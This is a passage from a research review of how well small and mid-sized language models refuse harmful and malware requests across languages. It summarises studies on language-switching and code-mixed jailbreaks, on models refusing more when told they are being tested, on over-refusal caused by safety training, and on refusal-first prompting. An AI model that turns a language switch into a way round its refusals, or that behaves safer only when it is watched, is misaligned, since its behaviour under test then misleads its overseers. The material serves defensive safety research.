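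The unsafe rate fell as the models' command of a language improved. The team measured accuracy on translated versions of MMLU in eight of the ten languages. Across all six models and those eight languages, the rank correlation between accuracy and the unsafe rate was −0.70. This may partly reflect differences between models, because GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were both more accurate and safer than most of the open models. But the pattern also appears within each open model, where the published figures give correlations from −0.72 for Qwen2.5 7B to −0.98 for Qwen2.5 14B.

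These results seem to conflict with the Somali ones. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 12% of harmful prompts in Somali, but gave unsafe answers to 45% to 54% in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts overlapped only partly and the judges were different, which may explain some of the difference. The risk may also be greatest in languages where a model is proficient enough to answer but not proficient enough to refuse. Llama's Somali would then be too weak for it to answer, and its English strong enough for it to refuse.

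The results for Qwen2.5 7B offer some support for this idea. On this multiple-choice test, it scored 45% in Bengali and 35% in Swahili, not far above the 25% that guessing would produce. It also gave unsafe answers less often in Swahili than in Bengali. On the AdvBench prompts, however, the order was reversed, with 36% unsafe in Swahili and 28% in Bengali. The Swahili figures are also the least certain, because native speakers checked a sample of answers in every language except Swahili.

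Forty of the 200 requests concerned cybercrime. Atil and colleagues report that the models usually resisted requests for harassment but did badly on cybercrime and misinformation. These results are averages over all six models and don't show how any one open model responded to cybercrime requests in a particular language. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers to at most 8% of requests in any language, so the weakness probably lies mostly with the open models.

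The ranking of languages holds only for plain requests. Under one of the two jailbreaks the team tried, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 74% of requests in English and 40% in Telugu, probably because it follows elaborate prompts less well in Telugu. The smallest models have the same difficulty in English. Someone who tested only jailbreaks could conclude that English was the riskiest language.

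The same small model's refusal rate varies widely even between European languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani) introduces RefusEU, a collection of harmful prompts in 12 European languages, with 1,400 test prompts in each. Two guard models labelled each answer, and GPT-4o-mini decided when they disagreed. The table gives attack success rates.

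| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| German | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| French | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Polish | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Italian | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Spanish | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Portuguese | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Slovak | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| Czech | 13.0% | 2.8% |
| Lithuanian | 15.4% | 4.9% |
| Slovenian | 33.7% | 7.4% |
| Latvian | 34.6% | 5.6% |

The smaller Llama did well in seven languages and badly in the other five. The larger one did much better in those five but slightly worse in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues class Polish as low-resource, meaning that relatively little training text is available. The smaller model still did better in Polish than in Spanish, so the low-resource label is only a rough guide to safety.

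Dahir translated one set of prompts, whereas RefusEU used language models to write new ones in each language, following the same list of crimes and styles, and kept those that two guard models both classified as unsafe. The Slovenian prompts may therefore be easier or harder to recognise as harmful than the German ones. This makes small differences in the table unreliable, but the prompts would have to differ greatly in this respect to turn a rate of 2% into one of 34%.

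OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had an attack success rate of 2% or less in every language. It nearly always gave the same one-line refusal in English, whatever the language of the prompt, which is safe but of little use to someone who doesn't read English. Mistral Nemo, a mid-sized model from 2024, had the highest attack success rates of the models tested. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lost more safety outside English than the 14-billion-parameter version.

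Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 13.5% of the German requests from HarmBench and 0.65% of those in RefusEU. Both studies still found that it was much less safe in some languages, including several with millions of speakers, than in English.

### When a model refuses more outside English

The refusal gap can also be negative. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, tested four open-weight models on 199 harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages. Three of the models are mid-sized: Google's Gemma 3 27B, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, and Sarvam-M, which the Indian company Sarvam built from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The fourth, Qwen2.5 72B, is larger. In each cell, the first figure is the refusal rate for an ordinary request, and the second is the rate when the researchers told the model it was being tested.

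| Language | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B | Sarvam-M | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.9%, 87.9% | 80.9%, 91.5% | 82.4%, 89.4% | 75.9%, 84.4% |
| Hindi | 79.9%, 91.5% | 76.4%, 89.4% | 80.4%, 92.5% | 78.9%, 86.9% |
| Bengali | 76.4%, 91.0% | 70.4%, 89.4% | 79.9%, 93.5% | 78.4%, 94.0% |
| Tamil | 74.9%, 87.9% | 64.8%, 88.4% | 80.4%, 88.4% | 59.8%, 78.4% |
| Telugu | 91.5%, 94.0% | 66.8%, 85.9% | 76.9%, 87.9% | 64.3%, 84.9% |
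| Kannada | 93.0%, 98.0% | 63.8%, 88.9% | 77.9%, 89.4% | 65.8%, 88.4% |

Gemma refused ordinary requests more often in Kannada (93.0%) than in English (71.9%), a refusal gap of −21 points. Qwen3 refused them less often in Kannada (63.8%) than in English (80.9%), a gap of +17. Sarvam-M's rates barely varied. Averaged over all four models, the refusal rate was only about 3 points lower in the Indian languages than in English, but this average hides large differences in opposite directions.

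Some of Gemma's extra refusals reflect general caution, since it also refused 14.5% of harmless prompts in Kannada but only 1% in English. The reported refusal rates in Telugu are probably too high. A native speaker reviewed 320 of the judge model's Telugu labels and rejected 68. In all 68 cases, the judge had labeled an answer a refusal but the reviewer considered it compliant. In the other four Indian languages, reviewers agreed with the judge at least 92% of the time.

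Unclear output was much less of a problem here than in Somali. The judge could classify at least 196 of the 199 answers in every combination of model, language and wording. Qwen3's lower refusal rate in Kannada was therefore mostly due to more compliance. It complied with about 36% of requests in Kannada, compared with 19% in English. Garg and colleagues counted an answer without substantive help as a refusal, so some confused answers may be among the refusals. If so, the difference in actual refusals would be larger.

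These models are bigger than the ones Dahir tested, and Indian languages have far more training text than Somali, so the contrast makes sense. The same refusal gap can also be more serious in a capable model. Qwen3's 17 points of extra compliance could matter more than Qwen2.5 7B's 71 points, where the output was mostly meaningless text.

### Telling the model that it is being tested

The second figures in the table come from requests with a note saying that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation. Garg and colleagues wrote each note in the language of the request. The note raised refusal of harmful prompts in all 24 pairs of model and language, by 13.8 points on average. The increase was statistically significant in every pair except Gemma in Telugu, which already refused more than nine in ten requests without the note. The average increase was 14.4 points in the Indian languages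 and 10.6 in English.

A note telling Qwen3 that it was being tested almost removed its refusal gap between languages. In Kannada, the gap shrank from 17 points to less than 3. If a model can tell that it is being tested, the test could therefore miss much of the difference between languages that ordinary users would encounter. The experiment doesn't show how often models recognise a test without being told.

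It is also uncertain whether knowing about the test caused the change. The note mentioned harmful requests and said the reviewers would record unsafe answers as failures, which is close to telling the model to be careful. It could make a model more cautious even if the model did not recognize that it was being observed.

A second comparison addresses part of this objection. Garg and colleagues wrote two milder notes, both saying that the conversation was being recorded. The first gave product improvement as the reason, and the second said that a safety team would check the answers against the rules. The second note produced more refusals than the first in all 24 pairs, but the average difference was only 4.6 points, and it was significant in just four pairs after correcting for multiple tests. The first note raised refusal by 2.5 points compared with no note. Most of the 13.8-point effect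 seems to come from the mention of safety, harm or failure rather than from monitoring itself.

The notes also made models refuse more harmless requests. With the strongest note, the average refusal rate for harmless requests in the Indian languages rose from 6.9% to 11.3%. The rate for harmful requests rose more, so the models distinguished between the two to some extent.

### Requests in two languages at once

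People who speak several languages often mix them in a sentence. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked whether it matters which part of a harmful request is in another language. They divided each request into two parts, one saying what the assistant should produce, such as a script or a set of instructions, and the other saying what the harmful content is. They translated one part or the other into Spanish or Chinese and left the words around it in English.

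The study tested four models on 190 harmful requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini are closed, and the researchers used DeepSeek's chat model and Mistral Small 4 through hosting services, so none of the results comes from a copy they ran themselves. In the table, a positive difference means the model refused more often when the first part of the request was in the other language than when the harmful part was in that language.

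| Model | Refusal rate, all English | Difference with Spanish | Difference with Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | +5.3 points | +5.3 points |
| DeepSeek | 97.4% | +5.3 points | −0.5 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5% | +0.5 points | +1.6 points |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4% | +13.7 points | +2.6 points |

Only Mistral's Spanish result remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The effect also appeared in the model's answers, which were unsafe for 11.1% of requests in English, 11.6% when the first part was in Spanish, and 22.6% when the harmful part was. Spanish is one of the world's most widely used languages, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the increase. With Chinese, unsafe answers rose to about 19% whichever part was translated.

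The reason the effect varied by model is unknown. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of requests in every version, so its refusal rate could vary little between versions. Mistral had the lowest refusal rate in English and the largest effect, but four models are too few to establish a pattern. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models may have been trained on different amounts of each language, either in general training or in refusal training, but they had no information about the training data to test this.

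Length also complicates the comparison, because the harmful part was usually longer. In the analysed requests, its Chinese translation averaged 14.3 characters, compared with 6.1 for the first part. The models may have responded to the amount of foreign text rather than its role in the request. That could explain some of the general direction of the results, but not why Mistral reacted so much more strongly to Spanish than to Chinese.

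The final sample of 190 requests included 39 that HarmBench classes as cybercrime and some computer-related ones from AdvBench. The published differences are for all 190 together. A malware request divides naturally into "write a program" and what the program should do, so it would be useful to know whether the differences are similar for malware requests alone.

### What human reviewers found in ten languages

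Most of these rates rely on a judge model, which may be less accurate in some languages. The best evidence on this comes from *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), which reports a joint test by government AI safety institutes and similar bodies. Singapore led the test, with participants from seven other countries and the European Union. It covered two open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Large, in English and nine other languages. The paper lists both models at 20 to 30 billion parameters. That fits Gemma, but Mistral Large is much larger and serves here only as a comparison.

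People who knew each language judged whether answers were acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. This differs from measuring refusal, partly because some prompts were harmless. The institutes called the models Model A and Model B in the published results, without saying which was which. On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Results outside English tended to be slightly worse, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of the English results. For both models, however, results for privacy requests were worse in English than in other languages.

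The human reviewers and the judge model gave different verdicts on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The disagreement in Japanese was larger than the difference in safety between English and any other language, which makes it large enough to create a false gap or hide a real one.

The judge's errors were also systematic, and the most common was accepting as safe an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful content. Vij and colleagues saw models give partial harmful instructions after a warning in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili. The same error might make models look safer than they are in the HarmBench and RefusEU tables, although those teams used other judges and the team behind the HarmBench table checked its labels with native speakers.

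Reviewers also found more invented or meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili, which is consistent with the Somali results. The models mixed languages in their answers in every language except English and French. In Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi, refusals were often indirect because a flat "no" would be impolite. A judge that looks for an explicit refusal could miss these and undercount refusals, whereas a judge that accepts a warning as a refusal overcounts them.

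### How much of this concerns malware

None of these six studies gives a refusal rate for malware requests alone in a language other than English.

| Study | Prompts on computer security | Separate result for them |
|---|---|---|
| Dahir | 15 of 100 pairs, including malware | Average refusal gap of 0.70 |
| Atil and colleagues | 40 of 200, on cybercrime | A weak category on average over six models |
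| Krasnodębska and colleagues | 100 of 1,400 in each language, on misuse of code | Combined with other subjects in the main results |
| Garg and colleagues | Not counted separately | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | At least 39 of 190, on cybercrime | None |
| Vij and colleagues | 251 on hidden or conflicting instructions | Weakest category, but not about malware |

The prompts in the last row come from a collection of cybersecurity tests, but they try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions or revealing a password and don't ask it to write malicious software. MalwareBench is more relevant, since one of its 11 ways of rewording malware requests is to translate them into low-resource languages.

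The general results may not carry over to malware, mainly because of code requests. A model that writes bad Somali can't explain an attack in Somali, but it writes Python the same way whatever language the request is in. If it understands enough of the request, it could produce a working program surrounded by meaningless sentences. Some compliant answers in Dahir's study were roughly like this, with a lot of code and little coherent Somali, though nobody tested whether the code worked. A model's poor command of a language may therefore protect better against requests for information than against requests for code.

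An attacker who speaks only English can also use a translation program to send requests in another language and translate the answers back, so the safety of a private copy depends more on its worst usable language than on its average. If the pattern for malware requests matches the rest of HarmBench, the relevant unsafe rate for Llama 3.1 8B would be closer to the 54% for Bengali than the 6% for English. Testing this would require a single set of malware prompts in several languages.

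## Why refusal weakens in some languages, and what multilingual safety training changes

Whether switching languages helps an attacker depends on why the model stops refusing. There are three plausible reasons, and the same model may fail for different reasons in different languages.

With *incomprehension*, the model doesn't understand the request, so it neither refuses nor gives a useful answer. With *failed transfer*, it understands the request and can answer it, but learned to refuse mainly in English. With *failed expression*, it recognises that the request is harmful but can't write a coherent refusal in that language. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of answers.

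| Explanation | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomprehension | Mostly off topic or meaningless answers | Equally bad answers | More general training in the language |
| Failed transfer | Coherent, harmful answers | Good answers | Refusal training in more languages |
| Failed expression | Garbled answers with little harmful content | Badly written answers, though perhaps on topic | Refusing in English, or learning to write refusals in the language |

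Failed transfer of refusal training is the dangerous case. It probably explains Qwen3 32B's extra compliance in Kannada, but not the Somali results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which hardly ever gave useful answers to harmless Somali prompts either. The harmless prompts can't show whether these models failed to understand Somali or failed to write it, because a useful answer requires both. Multiple-choice questions in Somali would help, since a model can answer them with a single letter.

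### Very small models in seven languages

Wang and colleagues also put their questions to the 59 small models in six other languages. The table gives attack success rates for five of the models. StableLM 2 and TinyLlama officially support only English.

| Model | English | Italian | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 76% | 59% | 17% | 19% | 3% | 0% |
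| TinyLlama 1.1B (v1.0) | 71% | 54% | 16% | 30% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21% | 17% | 6% | 21% | 13% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 23% | 21% | 14% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 10% | 14% | 13% | 16% | 6% | 3% |

StableLM 2 answered three quarters of the questions in English and none in Swahili. It is very unlikely to have learned to refuse in Swahili but not in English. Wang and colleagues conclude that such models fail to produce coherent text in Bengali and Swahili, so the attack fails even when they don't refuse. They suggest that the models learned some Italian and Chinese by accident, because both languages are common in internet text.

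For models that support many languages, the researchers report higher rates of harmful answers in Arabic and Korean, which they attribute to safety training that didn't carry over. The evidence for this is thin. Out of 70 questions, Gemma 3 1B gave harmful answers to five more in Korean than in English, and Qwen2 1.5B to four more. Gemma gave fewer harmful answers in Arabic than in English. The classifier that labelled the answers may also have missed some harmful ones in Bengali or Swahili, because it is built on Llama 2, which learned mostly from English text.

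### Why the risk may be greatest at middling competence

A simple formula shows why a model may be most dangerous in a language it knows only moderately well. To give harmful help, it has to understand the request, not refuse it, and write a usable answer:

harmful help = (share of requests understood) × (1 − refusal rate for those) × (share of the rest it can answer usefully)

The following numbers are invented, and they assume that the model can always write a refusal when it means to.

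| Command of the language | Understands | Refuses if it understands | Can answer usefully | Total refusals | Total harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 10% | 30% | 2% | 5% |
| Middling | 80% | 40% | 80% | 32% | 38% |
| Strong | 100% | 95% | 100% | 95% | 5% |

The weak model refuses almost no requests, yet it is no more dangerous than the strong model. The middling model gives seven times as much harmful help as the weak one, even though it refuses far more often.

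The idea that risk peaks in languages a model knows moderately well is an inference. No study cited here was designed to test it, but some published figures fit. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B, a small open model from the American nonprofit Ai2, gave unsafe answers in 60 languages. The rate was 1.3% in English, 8.5% in French, 33% in Czech and 35% in Arabic, but only about 6% in Amharic, Armenian and Georgian. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar but less regular pattern, with 7% in French, 31% in Bengali, 29% in Basque and 8% in Armenian. The study didn't measure how well either model knew each language, so low competence is only the most likely explanation for the low rates in languages such as Amharic and Armenian.

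### What researchers find inside the models

Researchers can also look for signs that a model has recognised a harmful request, whatever it goes on to write. A model turns text into long lists of numbers and updates them in a series of steps called layers. Subtracting the average list for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a direction from harmless to harmful. Researchers can compare the directions for two languages using cosine similarity, which is near 1 if the model represents harm in much the same way in both and near 0 if the directions are unrelated.

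*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) applies this kind of analysis to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, three of the four models in Dahir's Somali test. The direction associated with refusal was similar across languages, but the models' representations of harmful and harmless requests overlapped more in other languages, including Japanese, Korean and Russian, than in English. This overlap would presumably lead a model to mistake more harmful requests for harmless ones.

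*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) traced the process further in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. The study used 100 pairs of similarly worded harmful and harmless prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In the middle layers, the directions representing harm had a similarity of about 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between Indian languages and English. The model seems to recognise harm in nearly the same way in all six languages, although the signal was roughly one and a half times as strong in English.

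The internal change that accompanied a refusal appeared mostly in the last layers. Its direction was almost unrelated to the one for harm, and it depended more on the language. Each layer of Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few at a time. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose activity was most closely linked to harmful requests in each language. English shared five to seven of the ten with each Indian language in a middle layer, but at most two in the last layer.

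This is good evidence against incomprehension in Sarvam-30B. The model detects the harm, but something goes wrong before it answers. Failed transfer is a more plausible explanation than failed expression, since the model's developers designed it to write these languages, but the study doesn't rule out failed expression. Kompella and Mahajan call the separate sets of experts only a "candidate mechanism", because they didn't show that the separation causes the missing refusals. They found the same pattern of shared and then separate experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful prompts in Indian languages and 7% in English. Both models have about 30 billion parameters and handle these languages fairly well, so the results don't show what happens when an 8-billion-parameter model is prompted in a language it handles poorly, such as Somali.

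### How multilingual safety data are made

If refusal weakens because safety training fails to transfer between languages, the obvious remedy is refusal training in more languages, which requires data. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026) reviewed 43 papers published between June 2021 and June 2025. Of the 37 datasets with a stated size, 18 had fewer than 10,000 examples. About 90% included at least one of the languages with the most digital resources, and only 8% included any language with almost no digital resources. Many teams had machine-translated an English dataset. The most common subject was toxicity, such as insults and hate speech, which has little to do with malware.

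Neuwinger and colleagues, who work at ETH Zurich, have since built a much larger collection called MSafeTemp. They started from 2,500 harmful English prompts and used language models for every step:

1. A model finds the words that make a prompt harmful and replaces them with labelled blanks.
2. It translates the rest, and a judge model checks the translation.
3. It fills the blanks with harmful terms in the new language. Some are generic, and others refer to local groups, events or institutions.
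4. It also fills them with harmless terms. A request for a program that steals passwords might become a request for one that sorts photographs.
5. The judge model rejects prompts that are incoherent, or that are harmful when they should be harmless or the reverse.
6. A model writes refusals for the harmful prompts and useful answers for the harmless ones.

The fourth step matters most for reducing false refusals. A model whose safety training includes only harmful requests can learn to refuse anything with similar wording. Adding harmless versions of those requests trains it to respond based on a request's purpose.

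The result is about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. They all derive from the same 2,500 originals, so they vary less than 1.8 million independently written prompts would. The team kept 500 originals and all prompts derived from them out of training for testing. It made a second test, in 60 languages, from 200 HarmBench prompts. Safety experts who between them spoke 11 of the languages checked a sample and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some refusals counted as false were probably reasonable.

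### Training Apertus, Olmo and Llama

The team trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: two versions of Apertus, a Swiss model, plus Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1. They first fine-tuned the models on the refusals and answers, mixed with a larger amount of ordinary instruction data, and then used preference tuning to train each model on pairs of its own answers. For Apertus, 53,184 of the 58,272 preference pairs concerned harmless requests, so this second stage mostly taught the model when not to refuse.

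The table shows results on the HarmBench prompts, averaged over 60 languages. "Unsafe" is the share of harmful prompts whose answers a judge model from OpenAI rated unsafe. The researchers left out empty, endlessly repetitive and similarly unusable answers. "False refusals" are refusals of the matched harmless prompts.

| Model | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, after both stages | False refusals, before | False refusals, after fine-tuning | False refusals, after both stages |
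|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |

Unsafe answers fell in all four models, by a factor of seven or eight in three of them. False refusals also fell in both versions of Apertus. Olmo gave fewer unsafe answers but, as a side effect, refused a fifth of the harmless prompts.

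Two other judge models' safety labels matched the main judge's only moderately (kappas of 0.40 and 0.46), mainly because the main judge was stricter. By both models' labels, the share of unsafe answers from Apertus and Llama still fell by 6.5 to 17 percentage points, so the improvement doesn't depend on one judge.

The most interesting result concerns 16 languages that the team left out of training.

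| Model | Trained languages, before and after | Untrained languages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2%, 1.1% | 11.0%, 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3%, 2.8% | 15.1%, 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0%, 2.0% | 16.0%, 2.1% |

Some of the untrained languages are closely related to trained ones, as Bosnian is to Croatian. But Llama's unsafe rate also fell in Basque, which has no known relatives, from 29.2% to 1.5%. This supports the explanation that refusal weakens in these languages mainly because it fails to transfer from others. The models already understood the requests well enough to answer them, and training them to refuse in other languages was enough to reduce their unsafe answers.

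Some languages improved little or got worse, which the averages don't show. In Hausa, which was not in the training data, Apertus's unsafe rate fell only from 11.1% to 6.9%. In Amharic, which was in the training data, Olmo's unsafe rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Training may have made Olmo's Amharic coherent enough to be harmful, as the argument about middling competence suggests. The figure may also be unreliable, because there are fewer answers to score in languages where many are unusable.

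The first table understates the side effects for Llama. On OR-Bench, an English test of false refusals, its refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. The judge considered about a fifth of those prompts harmful, so some refusals are appropriate, but the increase is still large. Llama's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 84.0% to 68.5%. It also lost more than 8 points on MMLU, although Neuwinger and colleagues describe the loss of ability as concentrated in mathematics.

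Fine-tuning on safety data alone can make a model refuse harmless questions from people who defend computer systems. The team also trained the base version of Apertus v1.5 this way, and it refused 66.6% of 750 harmless English prompts about cybersecurity after fine-tuning and 4.1% after preference tuning. When the team added ordinary instruction data, the same base model refused 5.2% after fine-tuning and 1.4% after both stages. A business that fine-tuned its own copy only on refusals and skipped preference tuning could make the model nearly useless to its security staff.

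Not every recent model needs this kind of repair. In the same 60-language test, the mid-sized Qwen3.5 27B gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of the translated prompts and refused 3.5% of the harmless prompts. The slightly larger Olmo 3.1 32B gave no unsafe answers to the original English prompts but answered 13.7% of the translated ones unsafely.

### Training on refusals in 12 European languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with the training portion of RefusEU, which has 2,889 examples in each of 12 languages. Each example pairs a harmful request with a preferred refusal and a rejected unsafe answer. One version of Llama wrote the refusals, and a version altered to no longer refuse wrote the unsafe answers. Guard models then filtered the pairs. In a manual check of 100 examples per language, every preferred answer was a safe refusal. The answers meant to be unsafe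 were less consistent, and the reviewer judged only 57 of the 100 German ones dangerous.

The researchers started from copies of Llama 3.1 altered to remove the original refusals, so they could measure the effect of the new training alone. They then preference-tuned these copies on different mixtures of languages. The table gives the average unsafe rate across all 12 languages.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
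|---|---|---|
| None (altered copy) | 59.4% | 67.9% |
| English only | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| Six widely used languages | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| All except English | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Meta's original model, for comparison | 10.3% | 3.0% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough. Their results support this for the 70-billion-parameter model, whose unsafe rate in the six less-resourced languages was 9.1% after English-only training and 0.8% after training in all 12 languages. For the small model, English-only training worked slightly better than training in all 12, even with a twelfth of the data. The small model's safety training transferred poorly from Latvian to English. After training only in Latvian, it still gave unsafe answers to 35% of English requests, compared with 6% of Latvian requests after training only in English.

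English-only training caused a different problem for the small model, which often stopped answering in the user's language. The share of answers in the right language dropped by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, while the 70-billion-parameter model nearly always kept to the user's language. The small model seems to have learned to avoid harmful answers without learning to express a refusal in languages such as Slovak. The researchers also found that forcing a small model to answer in the user's language can make it less safe.

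These results may overstate how well English-only training works. The altered copies had previously been trained to refuse, and a little English training may have restored some of that behavior. A model that had never learned to refuse might need training in more languages.

The larger gap in the testing is false refusals, where a model refuses a harmless request. All the requests in RefusEU are harmful, and the preferred answer is always a refusal. The main tests covered general knowledge, which hardly changed, and fluency, but not false refusals. When Neuwinger and colleagues tried a public RefusEU-trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B on another collection of harmful prompts, it gave almost no unsafe answers in any of ten languages, but this test didn't measure false refusals either.

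### Malware in the training data

Malware makes up a small part of both training sets. In RefusEU, misuse of code is one of 14 subjects and includes requests about malicious browser extensions. MSafeTemp has two relevant categories, digital crimes and code misuse. Digital crimes make up 7.1% of the prompts derived from its original 2,500. Code misuse isn't among the ten largest categories, and only 9 of the 500 original prompts in the test set belong to it.

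Those categories are among the ones that most need attention. Before any extra training, seven leading open models did worse on digital crimes than on any other subject in MSafeTemp's own test, on average across languages. Olmo 3.1 32B gave unsafe answers to about 30% of prompts on both digital crimes and code misuse, compared with 10.7% overall. Nearly all the original prompts disguise their purpose in some way, so these rates don't apply to plain requests.

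The main results after training combine all subjects, so they don't show how much refusal of malware requests improved in any language. RefusEU also consists mostly of requests for knowledge about how to commit a crime, rather than requests for code. Refusal rates for these two kinds of request differ in English, so a model trained on RefusEU could learn to refuse to explain malware in Latvian but still write it.

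## Instructing the model to consider refusal first

In refusal-first prompting, the operator instructs the model to decide whether to refuse a request before answering it. Most firms that run a small model lack the data and expertise to retrain it in a dozen languages, but anyone can add a few sentences to its input. The instruction's effect depends on what the model learned in training, and the owner of a private copy can delete it.

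### Where the instruction goes and what the model does with it

The operator can put the instruction in the system prompt, directly before or after the user's message, or in several of these places. Training may teach the model to prioritize the operator's words, but nothing enforces that priority, and a user can write a message that contradicts the system prompt. As a conversation grows, the system prompt gets farther from the latest message, which is one reason to repeat the instruction.

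The wording can be general or specific.

| Form | Usual position | What the model has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| General safety cue | System prompt | Whether an answer would be harmful or irresponsible |
| Repeated reminder | Before and after the user's message | Usually the same, but with the instruction next to the request |
| Explicit rule about malware | System prompt, reminder or both | Whether the request is for something the rule names |

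An explicit rule might read: "Before answering, decide whether the user wants software that would damage, spy on or break into someone else's computer. If so, decline in one sentence. If not, help as usual." The last sentence is included because an instruction that mentions only refusal may make the model refuse more requests of every kind. Garg and colleagues tested safety-evaluation notes, which were close to a general cue, and found that the notes increased refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

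If the model doesn't have to write its decision down, there may be no separate decision, and the instruction just makes the answer more likely to begin with a refusal. Other versions of the instruction require the model to first write a verdict or restate the request in plain words. This text then influences the rest of the answer, and the operator's software can stop the model if the verdict is to refuse.

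A model instructed to consider refusal first may ignore the instruction, misjudge the request, or judge it correctly and answer anyway. It may also refuse a harmless request.

### A reminder before and after the request

The largest test of such an instruction on small models is in the 59-model study by Wang and colleagues. They tested Self-Reminder, an existing method that adds a general instruction to be a responsible AI and not produce harmful or misleading content. The instruction appears at the end of the system prompt and again after the user's question. It needed no extra memory and caused almost no delay. The tests covered plain questions and ten kinds of jailbreak, but not the one that unfolds over several turns of conversation.

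Averaged over all 59 models, the reminder lowered the attack success rate by at most 16% for any way of asking. The paper doesn't say whether this is a relative reduction or percentage points, and elsewhere it uses the percent sign for both. For example, it gives the difference between 45.7% and 18.6% as 27%, which is in points, and the difference between 43.8% and 37.6% as 14%, which is relative. If an attack worked half the time, a relative cut of 16% would leave it working 42% of the time and a cut of 16 points would leave it working 34% of the time, so most of the attacks that worked before would still work either way.

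The average combines very different results for stronger and weaker model families. In the stronger families, which include Llama 3.2, Qwen, Gemma and Phi, attack success fell to between 54% and 86% of its original value, so the reminder prevented between about a seventh and nearly half of the successful attacks. The reminder made little difference in the weaker families, and MobileLLaMA's attack success rate rose slightly.

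Wang and colleagues read the answers and found three patterns. They illustrate each with one model:

- Qwen2.5 1.5B began by agreeing to a harmful request, because the jailbreak had pushed it to start with "Sure". It then recognised the request as malicious and changed course.
- H2O-Danube2 1.8B acknowledged that it should answer safely, then gave harmful content anyway. The question was a plain one, with no jailbreak.
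- MobileLLaMA 2.7B answered much as if the reminder weren't there.

The researchers attribute these differences to how much "security awareness" each model already has. By this explanation, the word "harmful" in a reminder helps only if training has taught the model which kinds of request are harmful and to refuse them. H2O-Danube2 seems to have learned how to begin a responsible answer but not what to leave out of it.

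The two weakest models, both MobileLLaMA, scored 25% and 27% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. They may simply have been unable to follow an instruction of this kind on any subject, in which case their results are weak evidence about safety training.

Retraining helped weak models far more than a reminder to consider refusing. Wang and colleagues trained three models from the weaker families to refuse a changing set of jailbreak prompts. The average success rate of attacks on these models fell from 58% to 10%, although the training hardly helped against the jailbreak that builds up over a conversation. A reminder therefore seems least adequate for the models that most need protection.

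The test used only harmful questions, so it didn't measure how many harmless requests the reminder would make models refuse. It also had no explicit decision step, and a stricter instruction might have worked better on models in the middle group, such as H2O-Danube2, which registered the reminder but didn't act on it.

Yi and colleagues' earlier study of 13 small models does not provide a second measurement of this instruction's effect, because they ran the models without a system prompt and the two defences they tried filter or alter the user's request.

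### Safety rules in the system prompt

In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) tested a longer system prompt on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The system prompt listed prohibited subjects, supplied standard wording for refusals and stated that users could not override it. The team gave each model 74 jailbreak prompts, many of them long and combining role-play with attempts to cancel earlier instructions.

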